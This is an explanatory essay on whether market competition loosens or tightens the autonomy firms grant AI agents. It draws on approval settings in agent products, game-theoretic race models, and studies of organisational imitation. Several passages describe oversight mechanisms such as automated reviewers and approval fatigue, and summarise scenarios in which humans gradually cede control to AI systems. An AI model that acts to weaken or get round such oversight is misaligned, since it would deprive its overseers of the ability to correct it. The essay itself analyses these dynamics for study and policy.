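# Does Competition Loosen or Tighten the Limits on What AI Agents May Do Alone?

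## What an autonomy norm is and how competition could move it

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. The developer is the company that builds and supplies the model or the agent, and the deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work and sets its permissions. Every deployer has to decide which actions the agent may take without a person's prior approval. An autonomy norm is the usual decision on this in a firm or field. Deployers make the decision while competing for customers, and researchers disagree about whether competition loosens or tightens these norms.

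Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The retailer could have the agent read each claim and draft a refund for a clerk to accept or reject. It could let the agent pay refunds under $100 alone and send larger ones to the clerk. Or it could let the agent pay every refund alone. Software companies already describe arrangements like the second. *Customer service*, a sample agent from DBOS, emails a refund request to an administrator when the order exceeds a set cost. Salesforce's training course *Improve returns with AI agents* describes a retailer that can have its agent refer cancellations above a certain dollar amount to a service representative. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists large refunds among the actions that need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", which implies that the limit will rise.

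These arrangements use two basic settings. Under manual approval, a person must accept each consequential action before the agent takes it, while under auto-approve the agent acts without approval. The $100 limit applies auto-approve to small refunds and manual approval to the rest. A third setting, automated review, replaces the clerk with a second program, which blocks any refund it classifies as risky and lets the agent pay the others. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the manual for the programming agent Claude Code, describes all three settings, calling manual approval "Manual", auto-approve "bypass" and automated review "auto mode". In recent versions, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

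### What an agent can do and what it may do

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice that designers can make separately from capability. A weak agent that completes a simple task unattended therefore has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult its user before every step. The paper's scale has five levels, named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper also separates autonomy from the range of tools an agent has, so the retailer can also limit the harm an agent could do by restricting its tools. An agent that can only refund the card used for the purchase can do less damage than one that can pay any account, even if no clerk watches either.

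Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a procedure at the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers first grade what a system can do, which limits what it can be permitted to do. They then decide how much to allow by asking whether its actions are reversible, how large the impact could be and who answers for failures. One system finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do the whole job from a stated goal, but the company requires a person to supervise it and approve consequential repairs because a bad repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on. Another system could carry out multi-step work under supervision, but it only advises oil-field engineers because nobody can check its outputs against an outside source of truth or undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down a well.

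The company's own staff picked these two cases to illustrate their framework. The cases show that a firm can allow an agent less autonomy than it can handle, but they offer little evidence of how a retailer would act when a rival has just started paying refunds in seconds.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent performs. Rising scores on these tests show what deployers could let agents do alone, but not what they actually allow.

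### Why counting approvals is not enough

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, hold that an agent can gain autonomy only if something outside it directs or oversees it less often or less strongly. If that is right, more autonomy can mean less safety, but removing a person's approval reduces safety only if that person was paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated prompts stop looking closely at what they approve.

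The better measure is expected harm, which is the number of actions, times the chance that an action is wrong and nothing stops it, times the average damage such an action does to everyone it affects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the retailer receives 1,000 claims a week, including 20 fraudulent ones worth $300 each. Under auto-approve, all 20 go through and the retailer loses $6,000. If a tired clerk clicks through all 1,000 drafts and catches 5 of the frauds, it loses $4,500. If a checking program blocks 14 of them, it loses $1,800, even though no person has approved anything. With a sharp enough clerk or a bad enough program, the retailer would lose less with the clerk than with the program.

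Averages from ordinary weeks can also miss rare, large failures. Once a fraudster finds a flaw in the checking program, it may let through every claim of that kind until somebody notices. Anthropic's design takes some of this risk into account. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the reviewing program is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If the agent cannot make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The company's manual still warns that the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. A count of approvals is therefore not enough to tell whether a field that drops manual approval has become more or less dangerous.

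### The case that competition loosens the limits

A firm may loosen its limits too far even without a rival. Suppose dropping the $100 limit saves the retailer $2,000 a week in clerks' time but adds $3,000 a week in expected harm. The retailer bears $1,200 of that harm, and customers whose accounts thieves have taken over bear the other $1,800. The retailer gains $800 a week, but the retailer and its customers together lose $1,000. The $1,800 is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than whoever chose the action.

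Competition can make this worse. In a race to the bottom, each firm lowers its precautions because its rivals do, and all end up less safe than they would have chosen jointly. Retailers might all prefer to keep the clerk, say because one scandal would damage trust in every online shop, but none can afford to be the only one that does. A floor would stop this by holding every competitor to a minimum precaution set by law, contract or a standards body.

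The argument that AI agents are heading for such a race needs four premises:

1. Autonomy pays the adopter. An agent that waits for a clerk is slower and dearer than one that does not.
2. Much of the harm falls on others or stays unseen, so the adopter's accounts look better than the full tally.
3. Rivals copy the adopter, either because they see its gains or because they fear falling behind.
4. Nothing sets a floor.

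If all four hold, a retailer that keeps the clerk pays for its caution and gets nothing in return. Each loosening also then becomes normal practice, and the next one starts from there.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the fullest account of how competition could loosen the limits on agents. In its scenario, people check an agent's work carefully at first. After months or years without a correction, firms remove the checks to be more efficient. They then give the agent vaguer instructions, which require wider permissions, such as access to bank accounts or power over other agents. Companies that resist these changes lose to those that adopt them, and companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones.

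The story relies on a general claim that natural selection operates wherever there is variation, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks applies these conditions to AI systems, but permission settings seem to meet them too: retailers choose different limits, keep or copy the ones they have seen work, and grow at different rates. If firms with looser limits grow faster, the norm can loosen without any manager deciding that safety matters less.

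In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the claim from firms to whole societies. They argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state gradually, without machines suddenly seizing control. They expect that as AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply, companies that keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that cede control, perhaps until they cannot compete at all. They also give reasons to doubt that a floor on oversight will appear in time. The law imposes taxes and safety rules on human labour but few equivalent costs on AI systems, and regulators may adapt more slowly than firms deploy AI. Companies that profit from replacing people would also have the money and the motive to influence the rules.

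Both works reason about incentives, and neither measures what deployers permit. Hendrycks labels his story hypothetical. His historical evidence concerns how developers build AI, where systems that learn for themselves displaced older programs whose rules people could read. Those developers gave up transparency for performance, which is different from a retailer changing its refund limit. He grants that some economic incentives favour safety but says the desire for performance outweighs them, which is the point in dispute. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction is about systems more able than people at most cognitive work, so it may have little bearing on an agent that still misreads receipts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI.

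The selection argument also has a gap that matters for every later premise. Selection favours whatever makes a firm grow, so looser limits spread only if they are still profitable after the firm pays for its own failures.

### The case that competition tightens them

In a race to the top, a careful firm gains customers, contracts or standing, and its rivals raise their precautions to keep up. This argument also needs four premises:

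1. Failures hurt the deployer. A refund agent that pays fraudsters loses the retailer's own money.
2. Buyers can recognise care before anything has gone wrong.
3. They reward it, by paying more or by taking their business to the careful firm.
4. Large buyers, insurers and courts turn good practice into a requirement. A card company could refuse to serve a retailer whose agent pays out without checks, and an insurer could charge it more.

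The argument's strength comes mostly from its last premise, which does not require every shopper to study refund software. A few powerful customers, or one costly court judgment, can impose a minimum standard on firms that would never have been careful on their own.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write, "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They expect organisations to give an agent more authority only after it has proved reliable in less critical work. An agent that took its instructions too literally or lacked common sense would fail there, and its deployer would shut it down and redesign it long before it made a consequential decision. They therefore expect market forces to keep AI mostly under human control, and a growing share of human work to consist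 of exercising that control.

They accept that races to the bottom are old and common, and name garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation as examples. Firms in those trades could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and customers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was. On their account, the races ended when regulation made firms bear the costs through inspections, liability or labelling. They conclude that races over AI may happen but will be specific to sectors, and that sector regulators know how to deal with them. They point to driverless cars as a field where the more careful company has done better.

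The essay's history also supports the downward argument. If regulation ended the old races, the market alone did not, which supports the claim that firms lower their standards when no rule sets a minimum. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for exceptions. The gains from AI might be so large that the usual pattern breaks, or a deployer might be so big that its failure ruins others before it ruins itself. They exclude military uses from their analysis.

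They even agree that manual approval of every action will not last. They argue that such a rule gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. But while Hendrycks expects oversight to fade as agents prove useful, they expect other forms of oversight to replace manual approval. These include audits, monitoring, automatic stops when a system crosses a safety threshold, and access limited to what a task needs. For the refund agent, that would mean a daily cap on payments, an alarm when refunds to one address pile up, and a way to reverse a payment within a day. A retailer with those controls might dismiss the approving clerk and still lose less to error than before.

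Much then depends on whether anyone can trace a harm to the firm that caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to transport, where people can link a crash to a product and the maker's reputation suffers at once. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute how feeds have affected users and market pressure has not been enough. A refund agent's mistakes could be easy or hard to trace. If it pays the same claim twice, the loss appears in the retailer's own books within the month, but if it rejects honest claims for $15, few customers will complain and the retailer's financial results will improve.

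## What formal models of safety competition predict

The argument that competition causes a race to the bottom and the argument that it causes a race to the top both rest on claims about which choices benefit firms. Modellers use formal models to check whether such claims follow from the assumptions behind them. They list each firm's choices, set a payoff for every combination of choices, and work out what each firm would do if it wanted the highest payoff.

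### A game between two retailers

Suppose two rival retailers each choose whether to stay tight (keep the clerk for large refunds) or loosen (drop the clerk). A retailer that loosens while its rival stays tight gains 10, of which 4 is a real saving in clerks' time and 6 is profit on customers who leave the slower rival, which loses the same 6. If both loosen, neither attracts the other's customers, so each gains only 4. Each retailer that loosens also causes expected harm of 30.

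Assume that a retailer bears 20% of the harm it causes, or 6, while customers and others bear the remaining 24. If only one retailer loosens its limits, it makes 4 (10 minus 6). If both loosen, each loses 2 (4 minus 6). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off staying tight and making 0, but each does better by loosening, whatever the other does. If its rival stays tight, a retailer that loosens makes 4 instead of 0, and if its rival loosens, it loses 2 instead of 6.

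If a retailer bears 40% of the harm, or 12, it stays tight whatever its rival does. If the rival is tight, loosening now loses 2, while staying tight loses nothing. If the rival is loose, loosening loses 8, while staying tight loses 6.

Now suppose that courts and customers forgive a practice more readily when everyone follows it. A retailer that loosens alone still bears a cost of 12, but if both loosen, each bears only 8. Loosening against a tight rival still loses 2. Against a loose rival, a retailer loses 4 by loosening and 6 by staying tight. Each retailer now does best by matching the other, so the outcome is stable whether both are tight or both are loose. Which autonomy norm they settle on depends on what each expects of the other. With these figures, a retailer loosens if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so.

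| Harm a loose retailer bears | Both tight | One loose | Both loose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 each | loose +4, tight −6 | −2 each | Both loosen |
| 12 | 0 each | loose −2, tight −6 | −8 each | Both stay tight |
| 12 alone, 8 if both are loose | 0 each | loose −2, tight −6 | −4 each | Either, depending on expectations |

Loosening is worth 10 to a retailer whether or not its rival loosens, with 4 from saved wages and 6 from customers won or kept. If a retailer's blame does not depend on what others do, it therefore loosens whenever it would bear less than a third of the harm (10 of 30). If each retailer bears less than 4, both profit when both loosen, although outsiders lose far more than the retailers gain.

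Rivalry matters as well as the externality. If no customers switched retailers, a retailer bearing 6 of the harm would gain only 4 by loosening, so it would keep the clerk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of AI laboratories, separates the same two forces and adds a third, the lower value firms place on later profits. Competitive pressure is how much more a firm wins for each unit of precaution it gives up. For the retailers, it is the 6 in customers that a firm can win by dropping the clerk.

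The game identifies the conditions that matter, but it cannot show whether real retailers bear 10% or 50% of the harm. The published models have the same limit because their authors choose most of the values.

### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0, a rival's success is as good for a team as its own, and at *e* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

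Consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, so 1/μ is the competitive pressure. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one race out of *n*, and in those races it now runs ε more risk. It stops cutting when the gain, *se*/μ, equals the loss, 1/*n*. That gives

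*s* = μ/(*en*),

or full safety if the formula gives 1 or more.

With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2 and face 80%. If the two teams' enmity (*e*) falls by half, they take no risk. A large enough μ has the same effect, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

More surprisingly, information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero when nobody knows any team's capability, 33% when each team knows only its own, and 42% when everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually increases the risk too. But when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams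 reduce the risk, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins in a large field.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to prove catastrophic. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

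The effect of resources on risk also reverses at that critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but where there are few competitors they may also lower the risk, since firms can then put resources into safety as well as speed. Restricting computing power could therefore raise the risk in a market with few firms. In the model, mergers, resource rules, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help in some conditions.

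Commitments help in their model because rivals slow down when a competitor does. In the retailer example, a commitment would fail if each retailer bears 20% of the harm, because a retailer that publicly commits to keeping its clerk would lose customers worth 6 to its rival. If shared blame makes matching the other retailer the best choice, the same commitment would lead the rival to keep its limits tight too.

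### Firms that copy whoever does best

The firms in both of these models decide once. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts) pointed out that Armstrong and his co-authors had left out how teams adapt over time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) then modelled a race of many rounds in which firms tend to copy more successful ones. A careful firm pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while a careless firm skips them and moves at a higher speed, *s*. Firms earn income in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A careless firm may lose everything it has earned in a setback, or be found out and earn nothing for that round. Some firms are always careful, some always careless, and some start careful and then repeat their rival's last move.

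When the prize is near and much larger than the income from each round, the outcome depends on speed and on the chance of a setback, *p*. Two careless firms reach the prize *s* times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. As a group, firms therefore do better by being careful when

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Care spreads by imitation only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

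The 3 appears because a careless firm wins half the prize against another careless firm and all of it against a careful one, while a careful firm wins half against another careful firm and nothing against a careless one. The careless firm's total is therefore three times as large. If carelessness makes firms 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between these thresholds, all firms would be better off if everyone were careful, but they copy the careless ones. Below 33%, carelessness benefits the group as well as the individual firm, and above 78%, careful behavior spreads without regulation.

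When the prize is distant, income from each round matters more, and the outcome depends heavily on how often careless firms are found out. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a later paper on the same game, customers do not adopt the product of a firm that is found out. Han and his co-authors use sample values of 4 for the market per round, 1 for the cost of precautions and 1.5 for the careless firm's speed. If nobody is ever found out and the prize is too distant to count, careful practice is more likely than careless practice to take over only when the chance of a setback exceeds about 64%. If a careless firm has a 50% chance of being found out in each round, careful practice is more likely to take over even with no setbacks. A penalty that lasts through all later rounds has the same effect as certain detection.

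Han and colleagues also conclude that firms in a long race can be too careful, in which case weaker monitoring would raise welfare. But they measure welfare as the average payoff of the firms in the race. That average would leave out the 24 of harm that a retailer's customers and others bear, so the conclusion does not apply to agents that harm outsiders.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a version of this game on people. Paired participants chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. Unsafe moves had a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data supported neither the researchers' prediction that players would choose more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, nor their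 prediction that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices.

Among the 338 participants, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, with odds roughly 1.8 times as high in the fullest analysis. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence was weaker and depended on whether the analysis included each player's first move. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and individuals in a short game have no customers or reputation to lose. Still, the finding suggests that people may match a rival's risk-taking more readily than they respond to the size of the risk.

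### When restraint can hold

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, set out when a company would keep up its precautions voluntarily. Let *p* now stand for the company's confidence that its rival will be careful. Its payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is. Care is the better choice when

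*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Companies therefore have more reason to be careful when they trust each other more, when they gain more from all being careful, and when each loses less by being the only careful one. They also have more reason to be careful when each gains less by exploiting a careful rival and when they all lose more if none of them is careful.

Under the formula, if each retailer bears 20% of the harm, staying tight is worth exactly 4 less than loosening at every value of *p*, so in a single round even complete trust doesn't make staying tight the better choice. With shared blame, staying tight is better once *p* exceeds one half. Building trust between firms can therefore work only where the payoffs already give a firm some reason to be careful when its rival is.

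Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, have not raced to the bottom. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think the most likely reason is that firms in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. In the retailers' game, that would mean raising the 20%. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they treat care as all or nothing and assume that each company can see what the other does. They also assume that moving first is an advantage, though companies that enter later can learn from the leader's mistakes and sometimes do better.

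Formal models predict that cooperation is easier when companies meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other's carelessness. Suppose the two retailers, each bearing 20% of the harm, set their limits afresh every month. Each keeps its limit tight until the other loosens, then loosens permanently. A retailer that loosens first gains 4 in the first month and loses 2 in every month after that. Staying tight pays if the retailer values next month's money at two-thirds or more of this month's, a condition that almost any solvent firm would meet. But both retailers loosening every month is also stable, so repetition makes restraint possible but not certain. The threat also works only if each retailer can tell when the other has loosened, and a refund limit is an internal setting that rivals cannot see directly.

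### From a race to a market

Most of these models describe developers racing for a prize. Deployers, by contrast, usually compete for customers with no fixed end point. They can return an agent's work to a human clerk after a bad month, and they may lose business when an agent fails.

The closest published match is Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two developers earn profits continuously and can pause or resume development at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Racing is the only stable outcome if that risk is low, restraint is the only one if it is high, and both are stable in between. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both favour restraint.

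Without a finishing line, firms still hold back when they stand to lose enough themselves, as in the retailers' game, and expectations can decide the intermediate cases. Competitive pressure still matters, but the gain is now a flow of customers. Detection matters more than in a race for a large prize, because no distant reward outweighs the loss of current business. A deployer also loses less by waiting than a developer, which may lose the whole prize, though this may not hold if customers who leave for a faster rival never come back.

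The finding that knowledge of rivals raises danger carries over less well to deployers of AI agents. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are and can respond only by choosing how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits deployers better, because its firms can see what their rivals are doing and respond to restraint by holding back too, and deployers can change their agents' permissions at any time. When firms in that model can hide new capabilities for a time, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts.

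However, visibility does not always help. The earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart, and that firms may doubt whether their rivals are rational. With faster detection, a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, faster detection can therefore break an arrangement in which both firms would have stopped at once, and only even faster detection restores it.

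The models also differ on whether the risk of a shared disaster deters firms from deploying. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the decision about when to deploy, so a larger catastrophe deters no more than a small one. Fudenberg and Koh find that a greater shared risk favours restraint, in a model where firms can pause and keep earning while safety catches up. This disagreement often doesn't apply to deployers, since a faulty refund agent, for example, mostly hurts one retailer and its customers. For deployers, the share of the harm the firm bears matters more than the total.

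The effect of having many competitors is less certain. In Armstrong and colleagues' basic case, each extra team lowers every other team's chance of winning, so they have less to lose by cutting safety. In Han and his co-authors' model of a short race, a larger group is more likely to include one careless firm that takes the whole prize. A retailer among ten rivals may attract more customers by loosening limits, but it does not win the market permanently. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' results on resources also fit poorly, because a retailer that drops its clerk saves money and does not have to shift a fixed budget from safety to speed.

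The finding that firms may race at a loss partly holds here, but for a different reason. A retailer would not suffer from its rival's fraud losses the way everyone would suffer from a catastrophe. However, when each retailer bears 20% of the harm and both have loosened their limits, each loses 2. Neither will bring back its clerk on its own, because doing so would cost it 6.

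## Why organisations copy one another's practices

The imitating firms in Han and colleagues' model copy whichever firm earns most, which assumes that they can see one another's earnings, but retailers rarely can. A retailer may notice that a rival now refunds customers in seconds, but the accounts showing what the rival saves on clerks and loses to fraud are private. Sociologists and economists give several explanations for why organisations copy one another anyway. These explanations differ on whom a firm will copy and what would make it stop.

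### Three routes to similarity

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field become so similar in form. They called this process institutional isomorphism and described three ways it happens.

In the coercive route, an organisation adopts a practice because someone it depends on pressures it to. Suppose a large employer buys its office supplies from the retailer and won't renew the contract unless a person approves every refund over $100. The retailer then keeps its clerk, even if it trusts the agent to approve those refunds alone. ISO quality standards have spread through supply chains in a similar way.

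Mimetic adoption means taking up a practice because others have, without knowing whether it works. For example, a retailer can't tell from a short trial whether its AI agent will cope with the Christmas rush, so it adopts the refund limit it believes the best-known shop in the trade uses.

Normative copying happens through the professions. Fraud managers at different organisations may have taken the same course, which taught them that whoever approves a payment should not also make it. They then insist on a second check at each organisation they work for.

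An organisation can face several of these pressures at once. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) describes a case that DiMaggio and Powell observed at WNET, a public television station in New York. The Reagan administration had cut the government funding the station relied on, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants then advised it to replace its many small, independent departments with a more top-down structure, which made it look like other broadcasters. DiMaggio and Powell think consulting firms spread a few such models across many organisations. If one firm advised ten retailers on AI agents, all ten could end up with the same refund limit without copying one another.

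DiMaggio and Powell also argued that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force making organisations bureaucratic and alike. If that holds for AI agents, a retailer's auditors and largest customers may influence its refund limit more than its rivals do. But the theory doesn't predict that every field will converge. *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) points out that DiMaggio and Powell never meant to claim that convergence matters more than divergence.

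### When a firm ignores its own evidence

Firms may also copy others because they think the others know something they don't. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed how this can lead a whole population to the same choice. In an informational cascade, someone who has seen what earlier people chose does best to make the same choice, whatever their own information suggests. A cascade can form even if nobody cares about looking respectable and everyone reasons correctly from what they can see.

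Suppose retailers decide one after another whether to drop the clerk (the figures here are invented). Before any trials, there is an even chance that dropping the clerk is profitable. Each retailer runs a private trial that is right two times in three. It can see what earlier retailers chose but not how their trials went. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own trial.

The first retailer drops its clerk after a good trial, and then the second does the same. The third retailer's trial goes badly, but it can infer from the earlier choices that both of those trials went well. Each good trial doubles the odds that dropping the clerk pays, so two good trials raise them from even to 4 to 1. The third retailer's bad trial halves them to 2 to 1. These odds still favour dropping the clerk, so the third retailer does so despite its own evidence.

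The fourth retailer learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have dropped its clerk whatever its trial had shown. The fourth therefore starts from the same odds of 4 to 1 and makes the same choice, as does every retailer after it. A hundred shops without clerks would then reflect the results of only two trials.

In this example, retailers eventually settle on the wrong practice one time in five, because when two trials in a row agree, they are both right four times as often as they are both wrong. Copying does help, since a retailer that relied on its own trial would be wrong one time in three. But if 25 retailers published their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 4% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, likewise concludes that people who observe others can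 pool information efficiently or make mistakes together, and that a cascade blocks learning completely.

Cascades are also fragile, because the public evidence still amounts to two good trials however many retailers have joined. One published audit slightly more informative than a single trial would be enough to make the next retailer with a bad trial keep its clerk. Ohio State University lecture notes on the model cite eating oat bran and drinking red wine as habits that a little public information can change across a population.

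The model only partly fits refund agents, because a retailer can see how quickly a rival gives refunds but not what limits it places on its agent. The retailer might therefore copy the speed, guess at the limits, and end up with looser ones than the rival's.

### Keeping up with a rival

Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?*, distinguish copying for information from copying out of rivalry. A firm that copies out of rivalry wants to keep its position relative to a competitor or avoid tougher competition with it, and may have nothing to learn from it. In the earlier game, a retailer that bears 20% of the harm follows its rival in dropping the clerk even though it knows that both will lose money. Matching a rival can also protect a firm's relative position. If both retailers use the same agent and the same thieves rob both, neither falls behind.

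The two motives call for different remedies. A retailer that copies for information could learn as much from a bank or an airline as from another shop, and it would stop if published trials showed that agents lose money. One that copies out of rivalry follows only firms that compete for its customers, and it would ignore the same trials unless the losses exceeded the business it stood to lose to them. Publishing results could therefore correct a mistaken cascade but might do little about rivalry, for which a minimum standard would work better.

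Firms may also respond to what they expect rivals to do. *Contrasting Institutional and Game theoretic models to explain the Adoption Process* compares two accounts of how managers decide whether to adopt an industry standard. In the strategic account, managers consider how many firms will eventually adopt it and whether adopting would send a useful signal about their own firm. In the institutional account, they look at how many firms, and what kind, have already adopted it. A prestigious early adopter can shape how much autonomy a whole trade gives AI agents if managers follow past adoption. If they act on expectations instead, a widely believed forecast that rivals will drop their clerks could have the same effect before any rival has done so.

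### Telling imitation from coincidence

Researchers usually have to infer a firm's reasons for adopting a practice because they can rarely observe them. Tolbert and Zucker's well-known 1983 study tried to do this for civil-service reform, in which American cities replaced political appointment with hiring on merit. Before 1915, cities seem to have adopted the reform to solve particular administrative problems, and a city's characteristics helped predict whether it would adopt. Those characteristics did not predict adoption in later years, and Tolbert and Zucker concluded that later adopters acted because people had come to regard the reform as the proper way to run a city. The reform spread quickly where state law required it. Staw and Epstein (2000) cite the study as evidence that technical need predicts the adoption of an innovation less well over time.

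The test shows when need stops explaining adoption, which is weaker evidence of copying than observing it directly. Need could also stop predicting adoption because the neediest cities had already reformed and the rest differed little, or because researchers measured the wrong needs. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual* analysed the adoption of merit systems by 252 cities between 1900 and 1940, and found that local and state conditions largely determined when and where it happened, including a city's size, its share of foreign-born residents, its electoral rules and whether its state had a merit system of its own. Both studies can be right, because conditions that mattered over the whole period could still have mattered less toward its end. But the later study gives a reason not to attribute to imitation everything that need fails to explain.

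Organisations can also appear to copy one another when they are all responding to the same change. Suppose a supplier halves the price of its refund agent in March, and 40 of 100 retailers have dropped their clerks by June. A researcher may find that retailers tend to drop their clerks soon after their rivals do, even if all of them were responding to the price. A change to a supplier's default setting can have the same effect. When Anthropic made automated review the starting mode in Claude Code, many users' settings could have changed together without any user copying another.

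Similar firms also make similar choices for their own reasons, and two rivals can influence each other, so a correlation doesn't show which one followed the other, if either did. Better evidence would come from an event that affects only some firms. For example, the supplier might give one retailer the low price a year early. If that retailer's rivals then drop their clerks sooner than comparable shops elsewhere, even though the price they pay hasn't changed, imitation becomes more likely. The researcher would still need to work out whether the rivals had learned from the retailer or feared losing customers to it. One test is whether shops that know about the change but don't compete with the retailer also drop their clerks.

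### What surveys of AI users measure

Counting how many people use AI agents is easier than finding out why they started. *Deutschland bei KI-Agenten weltweit in der Spitzengruppe*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, describes a survey in which the computer maker HP questioned 19,506 office workers in 15 countries in April and May 2026. Of those in Germany, 49% used AI agents in their jobs. Neither this survey figure nor the adoption figures from the consulting firm McKinsey show whether employers were copying rivals, or what the agents could do without approval.

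The fear of falling behind that HP's survey records is workers' fear for their own jobs. Among people who used agents intensively, 43% worried that AI, or colleagues with more AI expertise, would displace them, compared with 27% of those who used only AI that generates text or images. Anxious workers might give agents more freedom to keep pace with colleagues, or check the agents' work more closely to prove their own worth.

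An executive's stated fear of falling behind a rival would be closer to the motive that Lieberman and Asaba describe, but it would still be ambiguous. The executive might expect to lose customers, assume that the rival knows something, or worry about looking old-fashioned to the board. The statement alone also wouldn't show whether the firm had loosened any agent's permissions.

TeamViewer's *75% of employees use AI daily, but 61% want human oversight* (2026) reports how much freedom people say they would give AI. TeamViewer, which sells software for remote technical support, commissioned Sapio Research to survey 4,200 people in nine countries in April and May 2026, split evenly between managers and employees. Of all respondents, 61% preferred AI to take no independent action, while 35% were ready to let it act more autonomously on their behalf. Of that 35%, 71% were comfortable only with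 defined tasks, so about 10% of the whole sample were willing to go further. Only 5% had no concerns about AI operating without a human in the loop.

These answers seem to depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, 70% were comfortable with AI acting autonomously as long as they could step in. If that figure also covers the whole sample, at least 31% of respondents preferred no independent action but also accepted autonomous action if they could intervene. Some of them may have been rejecting an agent they couldn't stop, rather than one that acts without prior approval. The answers also depend on the task. Among IT decision-makers, 99% would delegate at least one IT task to AI, most commonly system updates (61%). A person could accept automatic updates and still want a clerk to approve every refund.

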